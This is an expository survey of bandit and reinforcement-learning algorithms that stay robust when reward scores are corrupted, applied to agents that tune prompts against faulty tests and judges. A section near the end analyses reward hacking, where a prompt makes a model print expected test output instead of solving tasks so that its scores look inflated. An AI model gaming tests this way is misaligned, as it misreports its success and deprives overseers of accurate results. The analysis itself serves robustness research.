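Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, work with losses, meaning 1 minus the reward. When the learner pulls an arm, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it picked that arm and adds the result to the arm's running total. The division makes up for the rounds in which it didn't pull the arm, so the totals are correct on average. In the simpler of two versions, the probability of arm i in round t is

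wᵢ = t / (Lᵢ − x)²

where Lᵢ is the arm's total and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, an arm with gap Δ has a total about Δt higher than the best arm's, so its probability is roughly 1/(Δ²t). That adds up to about log T / Δ² pulls over the whole run, the same order as for UCB.

Tsallis-INF's regret on observed rewards is at most 4√(KT) + 1, even if an adversary chooses every reward. If there is one best arm and the corruption budget is C, regret is also at most of order A + √(C·A), where A = Σₐ log T / Δ(a). The square root is consistent with the lower bound above, which applies to single runs, because here regret is averaged over runs and those with negative regret offset others. Converting to true rewards can still add as much as 2C. Zimmert and Seldin suspect that their proof needs a unique best arm only for technical reasons.

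Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee for Tsallis-INF also covers rewards whose means drift, provided that the gaps between those means stay the same. An agent whose tasks vary in difficulty might be in roughly this situation. Zimmert and Seldin constructed examples of such drift in which UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) analyses an older bandit algorithm, SAMBA, under corruption. SAMBA is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts choice probabilities directly in the direction that raises expected reward. The leader is the arm with the highest probability. If the learner draws another arm a and receives reward R, it raises that arm's probability pₐ by α·pₐ·R, where α is a step size. If it draws the leader, it lowers every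 other arm's probability by α·pₐ²·R / p_leader. In both cases, the leader gets the remaining probability. On average, pₐ therefore changes by α·pₐ²·(μₐ − μ_leader), where μₐ and μ_leader are the mean rewards of arm a and the leader.

SAMBA stores only these probabilities, so a false reward affects later choices only through the shift it caused, and uncorrupted rewards gradually undo that shift. Once the best arm has at least half the probability, recovering from a corruption of size c takes about 4c/Δ rounds on average. Regret on true rewards is of order (K log T + C)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, which is true if Δ is treated as a constant. When Δ is small, C/Δ is much larger than the unavoidable C. The proof also requires α < Δ/(μ* − Δ), but a learner doesn't normally know Δ.

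The table compares the bounds, leaving out constant factors. S is the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the inferior arms. The last column gives the corruption term for the running example, where C is 100 and regret can't exceed 200.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Regret counts | Corruption term in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race | S·[KC·log(KT/δ) + log T]·log(KT/δ) | Observed rewards | About 15 million |
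| BARBAR | KC + S·log T·log((K/δ)·log T) | True rewards | 1,000 |
| BARBAT | C + S·log T·log(KT) + (K/Δ)·log(1/Δ)·log(K/Δ) | True rewards | 100 |
| Tsallis-INF | S·log T + √(C·S·log T) | Observed rewards | About 260 |
| SAMBA | (K·log T + C)/Δ | True rewards | 1,000 |

Liu and colleagues also ran simulations over 100,000 rounds. With ten arms and a corruption of 3,000 concentrated in the middle of the run, SAMBA averaged a regret of 1,055, compared with 3,520 for the two-copy version of the race, 3,599 for BARBAR and 3,323 for a method from the same family as Tsallis-INF. BARBAR's regret jumped right after the corruption, as the stretched-epoch example would suggest. SAMBA's lead shrank as C grew.

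They also count computing time as an advantage of SAMBA. A run took about 2 seconds, compared with 1,733 for the Tsallis-INF relative, which solves an optimisation problem in every round. The difference hardly matters for a language agent, because even the slower method needs only about 17 milliseconds per round, far less than a typical call to a large model. Zimmert and Seldin report that a few steps of Newton's method are enough for Tsallis-INF, so the long run time may be due more to the implementation than to the algorithm.

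### The constants at a budget of 2,000 runs

In the running example, with δ = 0.05, BARBAR's λ is about 10,000. Its first epoch calls for λ pulls of each of the ten prompts, or about 100,000 runs, but the agent has only 2,000. BARBAR would therefore pick prompts at random for all 2,000 runs and never use the scores. False scores couldn't affect its choices, but its expected regret would be 180, the same as for dividing the runs equally. The KC term in its regret bound is 1,000, which is five times the worst possible regret even before multiplying by the term's constant.

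The other algorithms' guarantees are little better. In the race, the fastest layer that can tolerate C = 100 is layer 7, which the learner picks with probability 1/128, so it would get about 16 of the 2,000 runs, fewer than two per prompt. BARBAT has the smallest corruption term in the table, but its first epoch would take about 39,000 runs, and the proof for its multi-agent version multiplies C by 2,880.

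Tsallis-INF has by far the smallest constants and uses scores from the first round on, but its bound of 4√(KT) + 1 is still about 567 here. If total corruption stayed at 100 as the number of runs grew, the guarantee on true regret would drop below the worst possible regret at about 20,000 runs, ten times the budget. If 5% of scores were false regardless of the number of runs, it would never do so, because the 2C needed to convert observed into true regret would be 0.1 per run, which already equals the whole gap.

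An obvious response is to shrink the constants, and Liu and colleagues must have done so for BARBAR. In their simulation with ten arms, the published formula gives a first epoch longer than the entire run even at δ = 0.05. The algorithm would therefore have chosen arms at random throughout, with a regret of roughly 40,000 or more, but they report 3,599. A BARBAR with smaller constants may well be a good algorithm, but the theorem no longer applies to it, so the case for using it rests on simulations.

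### Design advice that doesn't depend on the constants

The mechanisms in these proofs can still help an agent with a small budget. One of them, choosing at random which prompt to test, makes an attack much weaker. Suppose an attacker can tamper with 100 of the 2,000 runs but must decide what to change before the agent draws one of its ten prompts. Only about 10 of the 100 changes then hit the best prompt, lowering its measured pass rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 50 if they all hit it. The attacker could also use the same 100 rounds to raise one rival from 60% to 65%, because the corruption budget counts only the largest change in each round. A corruption budget of 100 is therefore still just enough to hide a gap of 0.1.

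This protection depends on the errors being independent of which prompt the agent draws. If the test wrongly rewards a prompt's outputs, it does so whenever the agent runs that prompt, so drawing prompts at random doesn't help.

Discarding old scores does more harm when the budget is small. If the agent throws away the first half of its scores, the standard error of the difference between two prompts rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07, while the gap it needs to detect is only 0.1. Keeping the old scores but storing them separately by period is probably better, because the agent can then drop a period if the scoring turns out to have been faulty.

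Retesting rejected options seems to give the most benefit for the regret it adds. In the earlier example, the agent rejected its best prompt after five false failures and has 1,800 runs left. If it uses a tenth of them to retest the five rejected prompts, each gets 36 more runs, and the retesting adds at most 18 to regret. Losing the best prompt for the rest of the run would add 180. If the new scores are uncorrupted, the best prompt would pass about 25 of its 36 runs, which should usually be enough to bring it back into consideration. Agents that rewrite their own code may get a similar benefit from keeping weak versions in an archive.

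In answer refinement, retesting would mean keeping earlier drafts and scoring them again, which takes little compute but is seldom done. Weight training resembles SAMBA in that past rewards affect later choices only through the current probabilities. SAMBA recovers from corruption because every arm keeps some probability and uncorrupted rewards keep arriving. A model that has almost stopped sampling a good strategy gets hardly any rewards for it, so its recovery could be very slow.

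The theory suggests testing all of these loops by giving the agent false scores for a limited period, then switching to true ones and measuring how long the damage lasts. An agent that retests rejected options should recover after a delay that grows with the amount of corruption, while the loss of an agent that permanently discards them should keep growing until the end of the run.

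## When a fixed fraction of every option's rewards is corrupted

An attacker with a corruption budget eventually runs out of changes, but a faulty test can keep giving wrong results as long as the agent uses it. The contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, therefore suits faulty tests better than a fixed budget does. In this model, each reward has a fixed probability η of coming from an arbitrary other distribution. Regret here is calculated from the true rewards only.

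*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) distinguishes three adversaries of increasing power. The weakest chooses all its false-reward distributions in advance. The second knows every true reward, past and future, but can replace only rewards selected at random. The strongest can also make the corruption coincide with particular true rewards, for example by replacing rewards mainly when a prompt passes.

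### How large a gap contamination can hide

Take the best prompt from the running example, which passes 70% of its runs, and a rival that passes 60%. Coin flips select a share η of each prompt's runs, and the adversary records all the selected runs of the best prompt as failures and all those of the rival as passes. The observed pass rates are then

best prompt: (1 − η) × 0.7

rival: (1 − η) × 0.6 + η

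With 5% contamination these are 66.5% and 62%, so the best prompt stays ahead. With 10% they are 63% and 64%, and the order has reversed. In general, the adversary can make two pass/fail arms look the same whenever

Δ ≤ η / (1 − η)

A gap of 0.1 reaches this limit at a contamination of about 9.1%. Beyond that, more data do not help, because a million runs would only measure the same misleading pass rates more precisely. The learner has no basis for choosing between the arms, and its regret can grow linearly with T. (Errors that strike all prompts alike, such as random flips by a verifier, shrink the gap but keep the order.)

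Graded scores between 0 and 1 are safe above the same limit, since corruption can't reverse the order of the two averages. Below it, the outcome depends on the shapes of the distributions. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the general rule that nobody can tell two distributions apart if their total variation distance is at most η/(1 − η). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, and for pass/fail rewards it equals the gap. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) shows that, for distributions over finitely many outcomes, the unavoidable estimation error has one part that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, and another of order η that never shrinks.

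Contamination below the limit still slows learning. At 5% contamination, the observed gap in the example can shrink to 0.045. At that gap, the agent needs about five times as many runs as it would without contamination, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Altschuler and colleagues prove that this kind of reduced gap, which they call the effective gap, determines how many samples a learner needs, up to a logarithmic factor. After 200 runs per prompt, a gap of 0.045 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, so at least one of the nine other prompts will more likely than not have a higher average reward than the best prompt.

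Over a long run, regret can be lower than the additive bounds in C suggest, because coin flips spread the corruption evenly across rounds, while those bounds also cover an adversary that concentrates its changes in a few rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the gap exceeds the limit, the best arm keeps the highest expected score, and even ordinary UCB has logarithmic regret. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes that contamination does not change which arm is best.

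An adversary that sees each result before deciding whether to replace it can hide larger gaps than one that chooses runs by coin flip. Coin flips waste some of the corruption, because a run chosen to become a failure may have failed anyway. Without that waste, corrupting 5% of each prompt's runs lowers the best prompt's success rate from 70% to 65% and raises the rival's from 60% to 65%, which is just enough to hide the gap of 0.1. In general, this adversary can hide a gap of up to 2η, where η is the corrupted fraction.

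### Averages that ignore extreme scores

Plain averages are much more vulnerable when false scores can lie far from the true ones. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a salary survey with answers between zero and a million dollars. If 10% of the answers are false, the average can be off by roughly $100,000. The median moves much less if most salaries are fairly close together.

Suppose a judge grades 20 outputs of a prompt. Eighteen honest grades lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and average 0.7, and two false grades are 0. The plain average is 0.63. A trimmed mean drops a share α of the grades at each end and averages the rest. With α = 10%, it drops both zeros and the two highest grades, and comes to about 0.69. The shorth mean averages the grades in the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of them. With the same α, it drops only the two zeros and comes to 0.7. It does better than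 trimming when the false grades all lie on one side, because it discards fewer honest ones.

Huber's estimator keeps every score but limits how far each one can pull the estimate. The estimate is the number θ for which the differences between the scores and θ add up to zero, after differences above β are replaced by β and those below −β by −β. With β = 0.15, each zero counts as if it were 0.15 below θ, and the estimate is about 0.68. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the median.

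None of this helps with pass/fail scores. If a share p of a prompt's runs pass, the trimmed mean is (p − α)/(1 − 2α), as long as there are enough passes and failures to trim. Trimming 5% at each end turns 70% into 72.2% and 60% into 61.1%, so the ranking doesn't change. The median is a pass for both prompts, so it can't even tell them apart. Any estimate that ignores the order of the scores depends only on the numbers of passes and failures, so it can't distinguish false passes from true ones.

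### UCB with robust averages

Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, use the trimmed mean and the shorth mean in UCB. They wanted bandit algorithms for education, where ratings come from people who may not be paying attention. Surveys they cite put the share of careless responses between 1% and 30%, most often around 8–12%. Their adversary sees all true rewards, including future ones, and may replace up to a fraction η of each arm's rewards with any numbers.

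Their algorithm, crUCB, adds a confidence radius of σ/(1 − 2α) · √(4 ln t / n) to the robust average of an arm with n pulls, where σ describes the noise in the rewards and α must be at least η. Regret is at most

8σ√(KT ln T) + 15 Σₐ Δ(a)

but only for low contamination. For the trimmed mean and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem requires α ≤ Δ/(4(Δ + 4)), where Δ is the smallest gap. In the running example, this allows only about 0.6% contamination, and the regret bound is about 1,570 when regret can't exceed 200. Niss and Tewari also give a bound for higher contamination, with an extra term that grows linearly in T. At 5%, the same calculation for rewards between 0 and 1 allows a loss of up to 1 per run, which guarantees nothing.

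crUCB did better in simulations than its guarantee would suggest. With five arms, ratings from 0 to 10, a gap of 1 and 1,000 rounds, contamination of 5% or 10% hardly affected crUCB, while Tsallis-INF got worse as contamination rose. Setting α somewhat too high did little harm, even when there was no contamination. However, the simulated adversary picked its false ratings at random within a harmful range, so these tests don't show how crUCB would fare against the strongest attack the model allows.

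*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* uses Huber's estimator instead, in an algorithm called HuberUCB, and proves logarithmic regret under coin-flip contamination. The true rewards only need a finite variance, but η must be below 1/5 and the gap must be large enough. For symmetric reward distributions, a simplified version of the theorem requires roughly

Δ · (3/4 − η) > 32ση

With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this allows contamination of about 0.5%, close to the figure for crUCB. HuberUCB must also pull every arm a number of times proportional to log t before it uses the estimates, because a robust average of very few scores can still be badly wrong.

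One of the paper's experiments used three pass/fail arms with true pass rates of 10%, 97% and 99%. The false results were nearly always passes for the first two arms and failures for the third. With 3% and 5% contamination, HuberUCB's regret grew logarithmically, while the regret of Exp3 and two algorithms for heavy-tailed rewards grew linearly. This is surprising because the gap of 0.02 between the two best arms is below the identification limit at both levels. At 5%, the 97% arm appears to pass 97.1% of the time and the 99% arm only 94.1%, so a learner can't tell from the scores alone that the 99% arm is better. The theorem assumes that the learner knows each arm's variance, which for pass/fail rewards nearly determines the pass rate. If the experiment used the true variances, that may explain the result.

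### CRIMED

*CRIMED* comes closest to a complete solution, for rewards that follow a normal distribution with known variance. It works for any contamination below one half and estimates each arm's mean by its median. The smallest gap that a learner can detect, in standard deviations of the rewards, is

Δ_min = 2Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − η)) )

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q.

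After some initial pulls of every arm, the algorithm repeatedly pulls the arm with the lowest index, n·D + ln n. Here n is the number of times that arm has been pulled, and D grows with the gap between its median and the highest median, after allowing for contamination. The algorithm therefore favors arms that it has rarely tried or whose medians are close to the highest. In the long run, its regret matches the lower bound, including the constant.

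| Contamination η | Largest hidden gap, pass/fail, coin flips | Pass/fail, adversary picks which results to change | Normal rewards, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 standard deviations |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.93 |

A learner can therefore tolerate much more contamination in graded scores than in pass/fail results. If a judge's grades are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of 0.1 remains detectable up to about 21% contamination, compared with 9.1% for pass/fail results. This advantage depends on the learner knowing the shape of the distribution of uncorrupted grades.

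In simulations with 1% contamination, the false rewards averaged 10 for two inferior arms and −20 for the best one, while the true means were between 0.8 and 1. An unprotected version of the algorithm had linear regret, while CRIMED's regret was logarithmic and lower than that of the method from *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*. The initial pulls can use up much of a short run. With ten arms and 5% contamination, the formula gives 119 pulls per arm for a run of 2,000 rounds, which takes 1,190 of those rounds. The researchers believe these pulls are necessary only for the proof, and a variant with one initial pull per arm had lower regret.

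*CRIMED* also shows that no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret without a known upper limit on η below one half. At one half, two arms could look identical because each could deliver its own rewards half the time and the other arm's rewards the rest of the time. An agent's developer therefore has to get η from outside the scores, for example from an audit. A small audit may not show which side of the 9.1% limit η is on. If five of 100 randomly chosen scores are corrupted, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 11%.

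### When the best arm depends on the task

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of the situation before each choice, much as an agent might read a task before picking a prompt. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study the case where an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of features in that description. Coin flips decide which rewards the adversary may replace, and the situations themselves can be arbitrary. For any fixed η below 0.499, regret on true rewards is at most of order

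ση√(K log(1/η)) · T

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. Earlier methods had a linear term that also depended on the full range of possible rewards, which can be far larger than the noise σ.

Some linear loss is unavoidable in the prediction problem the algorithm relies on. If the description never changes, the learner has to estimate a single mean from contaminated rewards, and its error can't fall below order ησ. An ordinary bandit can tolerate this error if every gap is large enough. In a contextual bandit the gap varies with the task, so there may always be tasks on which two prompts are too close to tell apart, and the learner can keep choosing the wrong one. With ten prompts, σ = 0.5 and η = 5%, the linear term is about 0.14 per run before multiplying by its constant, which is already more than the gap of 0.1 in the running example.

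### Why the fraction must hold for each arm

All these guarantees assume a limit on the corrupted share of each arm's rewards. A limit on the corrupted share of all rewards is much weaker. Suppose an adversary corrupts 100 of 2,000 runs, or 5%, and all of them belong to one prompt that the agent has tried 200 times. Half of that prompt's scores are then false. At η = 1/2 the identification limit is 1, so the adversary can hide a gap of any size. If the false scores are all zeros, trimming 5% of the prompt's scores at each end would remove at most 10 of them and leave at least 90.

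Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting rewards from descriptions. If only 5% of tasks reveal the difference between two hypotheses, an adversary that chooses which 5% of results to corrupt will corrupt the results of those tasks, and the learner can't tell which hypothesis is true. This can't happen when a coin flip decides whether each run's result is corrupted, because the flip doesn't depend on the arm or the task.

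Even corrupting each reward independently at random keeps the shares equal only on average. If an agent tries each of ten prompts 20 times with 5% contamination, there is a 54% chance that at least one prompt gets three or more corrupted scores, which is at least 15% of its total. Niss and Tewari rule out such early bad luck by assuming that the limit holds for each arm at every moment, so at 5%, none of an arm's first 19 rewards may be corrupted. When they broke this assumption in a simulation by putting all the corruption at the start, every algorithm they tested did poorly, although Tsallis-INF and one other recovered somewhat.

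### Agents that score each draft only once

A loop that scores each draft only once can't benefit from robust averaging, because the trimmed mean, the median and Huber's estimate of a single score all equal that score. Suppose an agent writes 20 drafts, has a judge grade each one once and keeps the draft with the highest grade. If each grade has a 5% chance of being a false top mark, at least one draft gets such a mark 64% of the time, and the agent will probably keep it.

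Grading each draft five times and using the median as its score lowers the chance that any of the 20 drafts gets a false top mark to about 2%. This takes 100 grades instead of 20, and it works only if the judge's errors are independent from one grading to the next. Repeating a unit test helps little, because a test that wrongly accepts a draft will usually accept it again.

Prompt search is better suited to trimming because the agent normally runs each prompt on many tasks. If extreme values randomly replace a small share of a judge's grades, an optimiser that compares trimmed means should choose better prompts than one that compares plain averages. With pass/fail tests, both optimisers should choose the same prompts. Answer refinement should gain nothing from trimming unless the agent grades each draft repeatedly.

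## When the corruption depends on the action chosen

A flaw in a test usually gives false passes only to outputs that trigger it, so the amount of corruption the learner receives depends on what it chooses. Corruption by coin flip, in contrast, affects every prompt at the same rate. If the options share features, a false score for one also distorts the estimates for others.

### Options that share features

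Suppose an agent builds its prompts from nine optional instructions, such as an instruction to show the working or to check the answer. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible prompts, far too many to estimate separately in 10,000 runs. But if each instruction raises or lowers the pass rate by a fixed amount, whatever the other instructions are, the agent only has to estimate ten numbers, a baseline and nine effects. This is an example of a linear bandit. Each option a is a list of d features, and its true mean reward is

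μ(a) = a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_d·θ_d

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret without corruption is d√T, or 1,000, compared with √(KT), or about 2,260, for 512 separate arms.

Errors spread in the same way. If the test wrongly passes outputs that show their working, the agent overestimates the effect of the instruction to show working. This raises the estimated pass rate of all 256 prompts that contain the instruction, including prompts the agent has never run.

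### The weak and the strong measure

Let εₜ(a) be the change that the adversary would make to the reward in round t if the learner picked option a. There are two ways to add up these changes:

weak measure: C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |εₜ(a)|

strong measure: C = Σₜ |εₜ(aₜ)|

where aₜ is the option the learner actually picked. The corruption budget of the earlier sections is the weak measure, and the strong measure is never larger.

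*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two measures match two kinds of adversary. An adversary that acts before seeing the choice has to commit to a maximum change that holds for every option, and the weak measure adds up these maximums. If the adversary acts afterwards, only the change it makes counts. It could still have written a plan beforehand, with one entry for each option, because the plan depends only on earlier rounds. It carries out only the entry for the option the learner chooses, and the strong measure counts only that entry. A regret bound in terms of the strong measure therefore holds even against an adversary that sees the choice first.

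For a learner that knows the relevant total, the best possible rates are, up to logarithmic factors,

d√T + √d·C∞ for the weak measure

d√T + d·C for the strong measure

With d = 10, T = 10,000 and both measures at 100, the part of each bound that doesn't depend on corruption is 1,000. The corruption term is about 316 for the weak measure and 1,000 for the strong one. The strong measure's term is larger because a value of 100 doesn't limit the corruption the adversary planned for options the learner didn't pick. If most of the planned corruption concerns an option the learner rarely picks, C is much smaller than C∞, and d·C is the better bound.

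Liu and colleagues achieve both rates with a form of arm elimination in which each epoch is twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, the algorithm chooses how often to test each remaining option to make the least certain estimate as precise as possible. In every round it draws an option at random with these frequencies. At the end of the epoch it fits θ to the scores and drops the options that look clearly worse than the best one, after allowing for corruption.

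The factors d and √d come from the fit. The estimate for any option is a weighted sum of the scores in the epoch. If the epoch has m rounds, a single score can have a weight of up to d/m, but the typical weight (the root mean square) is at most √d/m. An adversary that sees each choice can wait for the scores with the largest weights and change those. If it has to act before seeing the choice, its changes affect scores of all weights.

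This argument depends on the random draws, and Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can achieve the rate with √d·C∞. For any algorithm, some adversary that sees the choices can cause regret of order d√T + d·C. If the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can compute each choice before the round begins and plan to corrupt only that option's score. The learner still receives the same scores and makes the same choices, so its regret is unchanged. But the largest planned change in each round is now the change to the chosen option, so C∞ equals C and the regret is of order d√T + d·C∞. Some earlier elimination algorithms specified only how many times to test each option, and running those tests in a fixed order would lose the better guarantee.

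### Giving less weight to uncertain observations

OFUL, the counterpart of UCB for linear bandits, fits θ by regression after every round, then picks the option with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. A score for an option with high uncertainty u strongly influences the fit, because few other scores bear on the same features. To allow for false scores on such options, earlier analyses widened the confidence radius by about C, which adds a term of order C√T to the regret. In the example this term is 10,000, as large as the worst possible regret.

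He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead give each score a weight in the regression:

w = min(1, α/u)

Measured relative to the learner's own uncertainty, a false score of size c can shift the fit by at most c·w·u, which never exceeds α·c, so all false scores together can shift it by at most α·C. If α is about σ√d/C, where σ describes the noise in the rewards, this shift is no larger than the ordinary sampling error. The regret is then of order d√T + d·C, the best possible rate for the strong measure.

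The method discounts every score for an unfamiliar option without detecting which scores are false, and the discount can be severe. With d = 10, C = 100 and σ = 0.5, α is about 0.02. If the agent tests a feature on its own, a rough calculation suggests that the first score would get about 1% of full weight, and scores would reach full weight only after about 4,600 runs.

The learner also needs to know C to set α. He and colleagues prove that a learner without this knowledge can't combine low regret on uncorrupted scores with robustness to a large C. As in the lower bound for ordinary bandits, a learner with low regret rarely checks rejected options. If its regret on uncorrupted scores is at most R and there are about d unrelated bad options, it tries at least one of them only about R/d times. An adversary with a total corruption of about R/d can then hide that this option is actually the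 best, which makes regret linear. For a learner with the best possible regret on uncorrupted scores, d√T, the critical amount of corruption is about √T, or 100 in a run of 10,000. He and colleagues' algorithm comes as close to this limit as any algorithm can. If the learner assumes that C is √T, its regret is of order d√T whenever C is no larger than that.

Their guarantee also covers options that change from round to round, as when an agent reads a task before choosing a prompt for it. Liu and colleagues left open whether √d·C∞ is achievable in that case. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a rate of d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞ when each situation depends at random on the previous one, without requiring C∞ to be known. The best strong rate when θ itself may change in every round was also an open problem, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits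 with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a nearly optimal answer. Bounds that don't assume a linear formula can be much weaker. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), the number of corrupted rounds multiplies T under a square root, so with 100 corrupted rounds out of 10,000, that root alone is 1,000.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent that fixes a bug may read files, edit code and run tests before it receives a score. Episodic reinforcement learning models such tasks. Each episode has H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state and chooses one of A actions, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The adversary can now corrupt the transitions as well as the rewards, for example by making a tool return an error that sends the agent to a state it would normally avoid.

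Several of the robust bandit algorithms rely on arm elimination, which fails in such tasks even without corruption. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues prove this in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), using a task that works like a combination lock. At each step, one action leads onwards and all the others lead to a dead end. The only reward comes from taking the right action at every step.

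A learner that picks at random among the actions it hasn't ruled out finds the combination with probability 1/A^H per episode. Until it does, every episode ends without a reward, just as in a task with no reward, where all actions are equally good, so the learner has no basis for ruling any out. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about a million combinations, and the theorem implies that the learner loses at least an eighth of the possible reward over the first 262,000 episodes.

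A UCB-style optimistic learner does much better, because its uncertainty bonus directs it to untried actions at the furthest point it has reached. Lykouris and colleagues protect it against early false rewards by combining optimism with the layers from the multi-layer race. Each layer follows an optimistic policy but may use only actions that could still be optimal according to the next slower, more robust layer.

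This raises two problems that don't occur in bandits. The first is that the layers visit different states, so a slow layer may have no data on the states where a fast layer needs correcting. The algorithm therefore switches to a slower layer with a small probability at every step of an episode, so that the slower layer can learn what happens from the states the fast layer reaches.

The second problem is that an optimistic learner stops choosing a bad action without showing that it is bad. Each layer therefore computes both a lower and an upper limit on the value of every action, and rules out any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. It computes these limits from its own small sample and from the data of all layers, with an extra allowance for corruption in the shared data. The algorithm repeats the comparison before every episode, so a ruled-out action can come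 back.

The resulting bound is of order (1 + C)√T + C², where T is now the number of episodes and C counts the corrupted ones, however small the changes in them. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure the size of the changes, with separate totals for rewards, Cʳ, and transitions, Cᵖ. They treat each policy as an arm in a version of BARBAR and obtain a bound of order √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) against an adversary that acts before seeing the policy. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the corruption term is just Cʳ, so the squared term comes from the transitions. The method needs a lot of computing time because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and steps.

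*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) removes the squared term even when transitions are corrupted and C is unknown. Like the multi-layer race, its method runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each designed for a guess of C twice as large as the last. It picks one copy at random for each episode, with lower probability for larger guesses. If a copy with a small guess gets clearly less reward than a copy with a larger one, the small guess must be wrong, so the learner drops that copy and restarts the rest.

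The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps. The last two columns assume 10,000 episodes with a reward of at most 1 each, so regret can't exceed 10,000.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Bound at C = 20 | Bound at C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)√T + C² | 2,500 | 20,100 |
| Chen and colleagues | √T + C² | 500 | 10,100 |
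| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 120 | 200 |

The method of Wei and colleagues, applied to linear bandits, also gives the rate with √d·C∞ when the learner doesn't know C∞, with an extra logarithmic factor. Like the race, it requires the adversary to act before the learner draws its action.

If an adversary can change the transitions in every episode, the worst-case regret is of order √((SA)^H · T), according to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026). With S = 5 states, A = 2 actions and H = 6 steps, this is 1,000√T. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) finds that when a fixed fraction of rewards is corrupted, the error of the learned policy includes a lasting term proportional to that fraction, and proves that no algorithm can avoid it.

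### An exploit that never stops

Reward hacking can make the total corruption grow in proportion to the number of rounds, just as a fixed share of false scores does. Suppose one prompt leads the model to print the expected test output without solving the task, which always adds 0.5 to the prompt's pass rate. The model solves 30% of the tasks with this prompt but appears to solve 80%, while it solves 70% with the best prompt that doesn't cause reward hacking.

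The weak measure grows by 0.5 in every run, whether or not the agent uses the prompt, and reaches 5,000 after 10,000 runs. The strong measure grows only when the agent uses the prompt. But this prompt has the highest average score, so any learner that follows the scores will settle on it, and the strong measure will then also grow by about 0.5 per run. Both regret bounds are then linear in T and exceed the largest possible regret. The actual regret also grows linearly, by 0.4 per run.

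A larger corruption budget only postpones the problem, since the exploit uses up a budget of 100 in 200 runs and a budget of 1,000 in 2,000. With d = 10, an exploit that adds just 0.1 to the score of the prompt the agent settles on makes d·C as large as T. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the exploit's scores are the same as those of a prompt that actually solves 80% of the tasks. The check used by Wei and colleagues doesn't help either, because it compares observed rewards, and a copy that has settled on the exploit earns more than the others.

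An exploit does much less damage if another prompt still scores higher than the exploited one. Suppose the exploited prompt solves 10% of the tasks but appears to solve 60%. If the agent estimates each prompt separately, UCB uses this prompt at most about 11,000 times in a million runs, the same limit as for a prompt that really solves 60%. The strong measure is then at most 5,500, compared with 500,000 for the weak measure.

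### Errors that shrink as options get better

Theorists have studied a condition under which permanent errors are harmless. Misspecification means that the learner's formula doesn't fit the rewards exactly. If the error can be equally large for every option, regret is linear in the worst case. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger errors for worse options, since a learner mainly needs accurate estimates of the good ones. Let f(a) be the average reward that the learner receives from option a, and Δ(a) the amount by which f(a) falls short of the highest such average. The condition, also called gap-dependent misspecification, is

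|f(a) − a·θ| ≤ ρ·Δ(a)

For the best option Δ is zero, so the formula has to be exact.

Liu and colleagues treat the error f(a) − a·θ as corruption of an exactly linear problem. Under the condition, the strong measure C is at most ρ times the regret R, because both are sums over the options that the learner picked. Putting this into the strong bound gives, in outline,

R ≤ d√T + d·ρ·R

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), the last term is at most R/2, so R is at most 2d√T. Even if the errors never stop, they at most double the bound. Liu and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that tolerates values of ρ up to order 1/√d. They prove that regret can be linear if ρ exceeds that order by more than a logarithmic factor.

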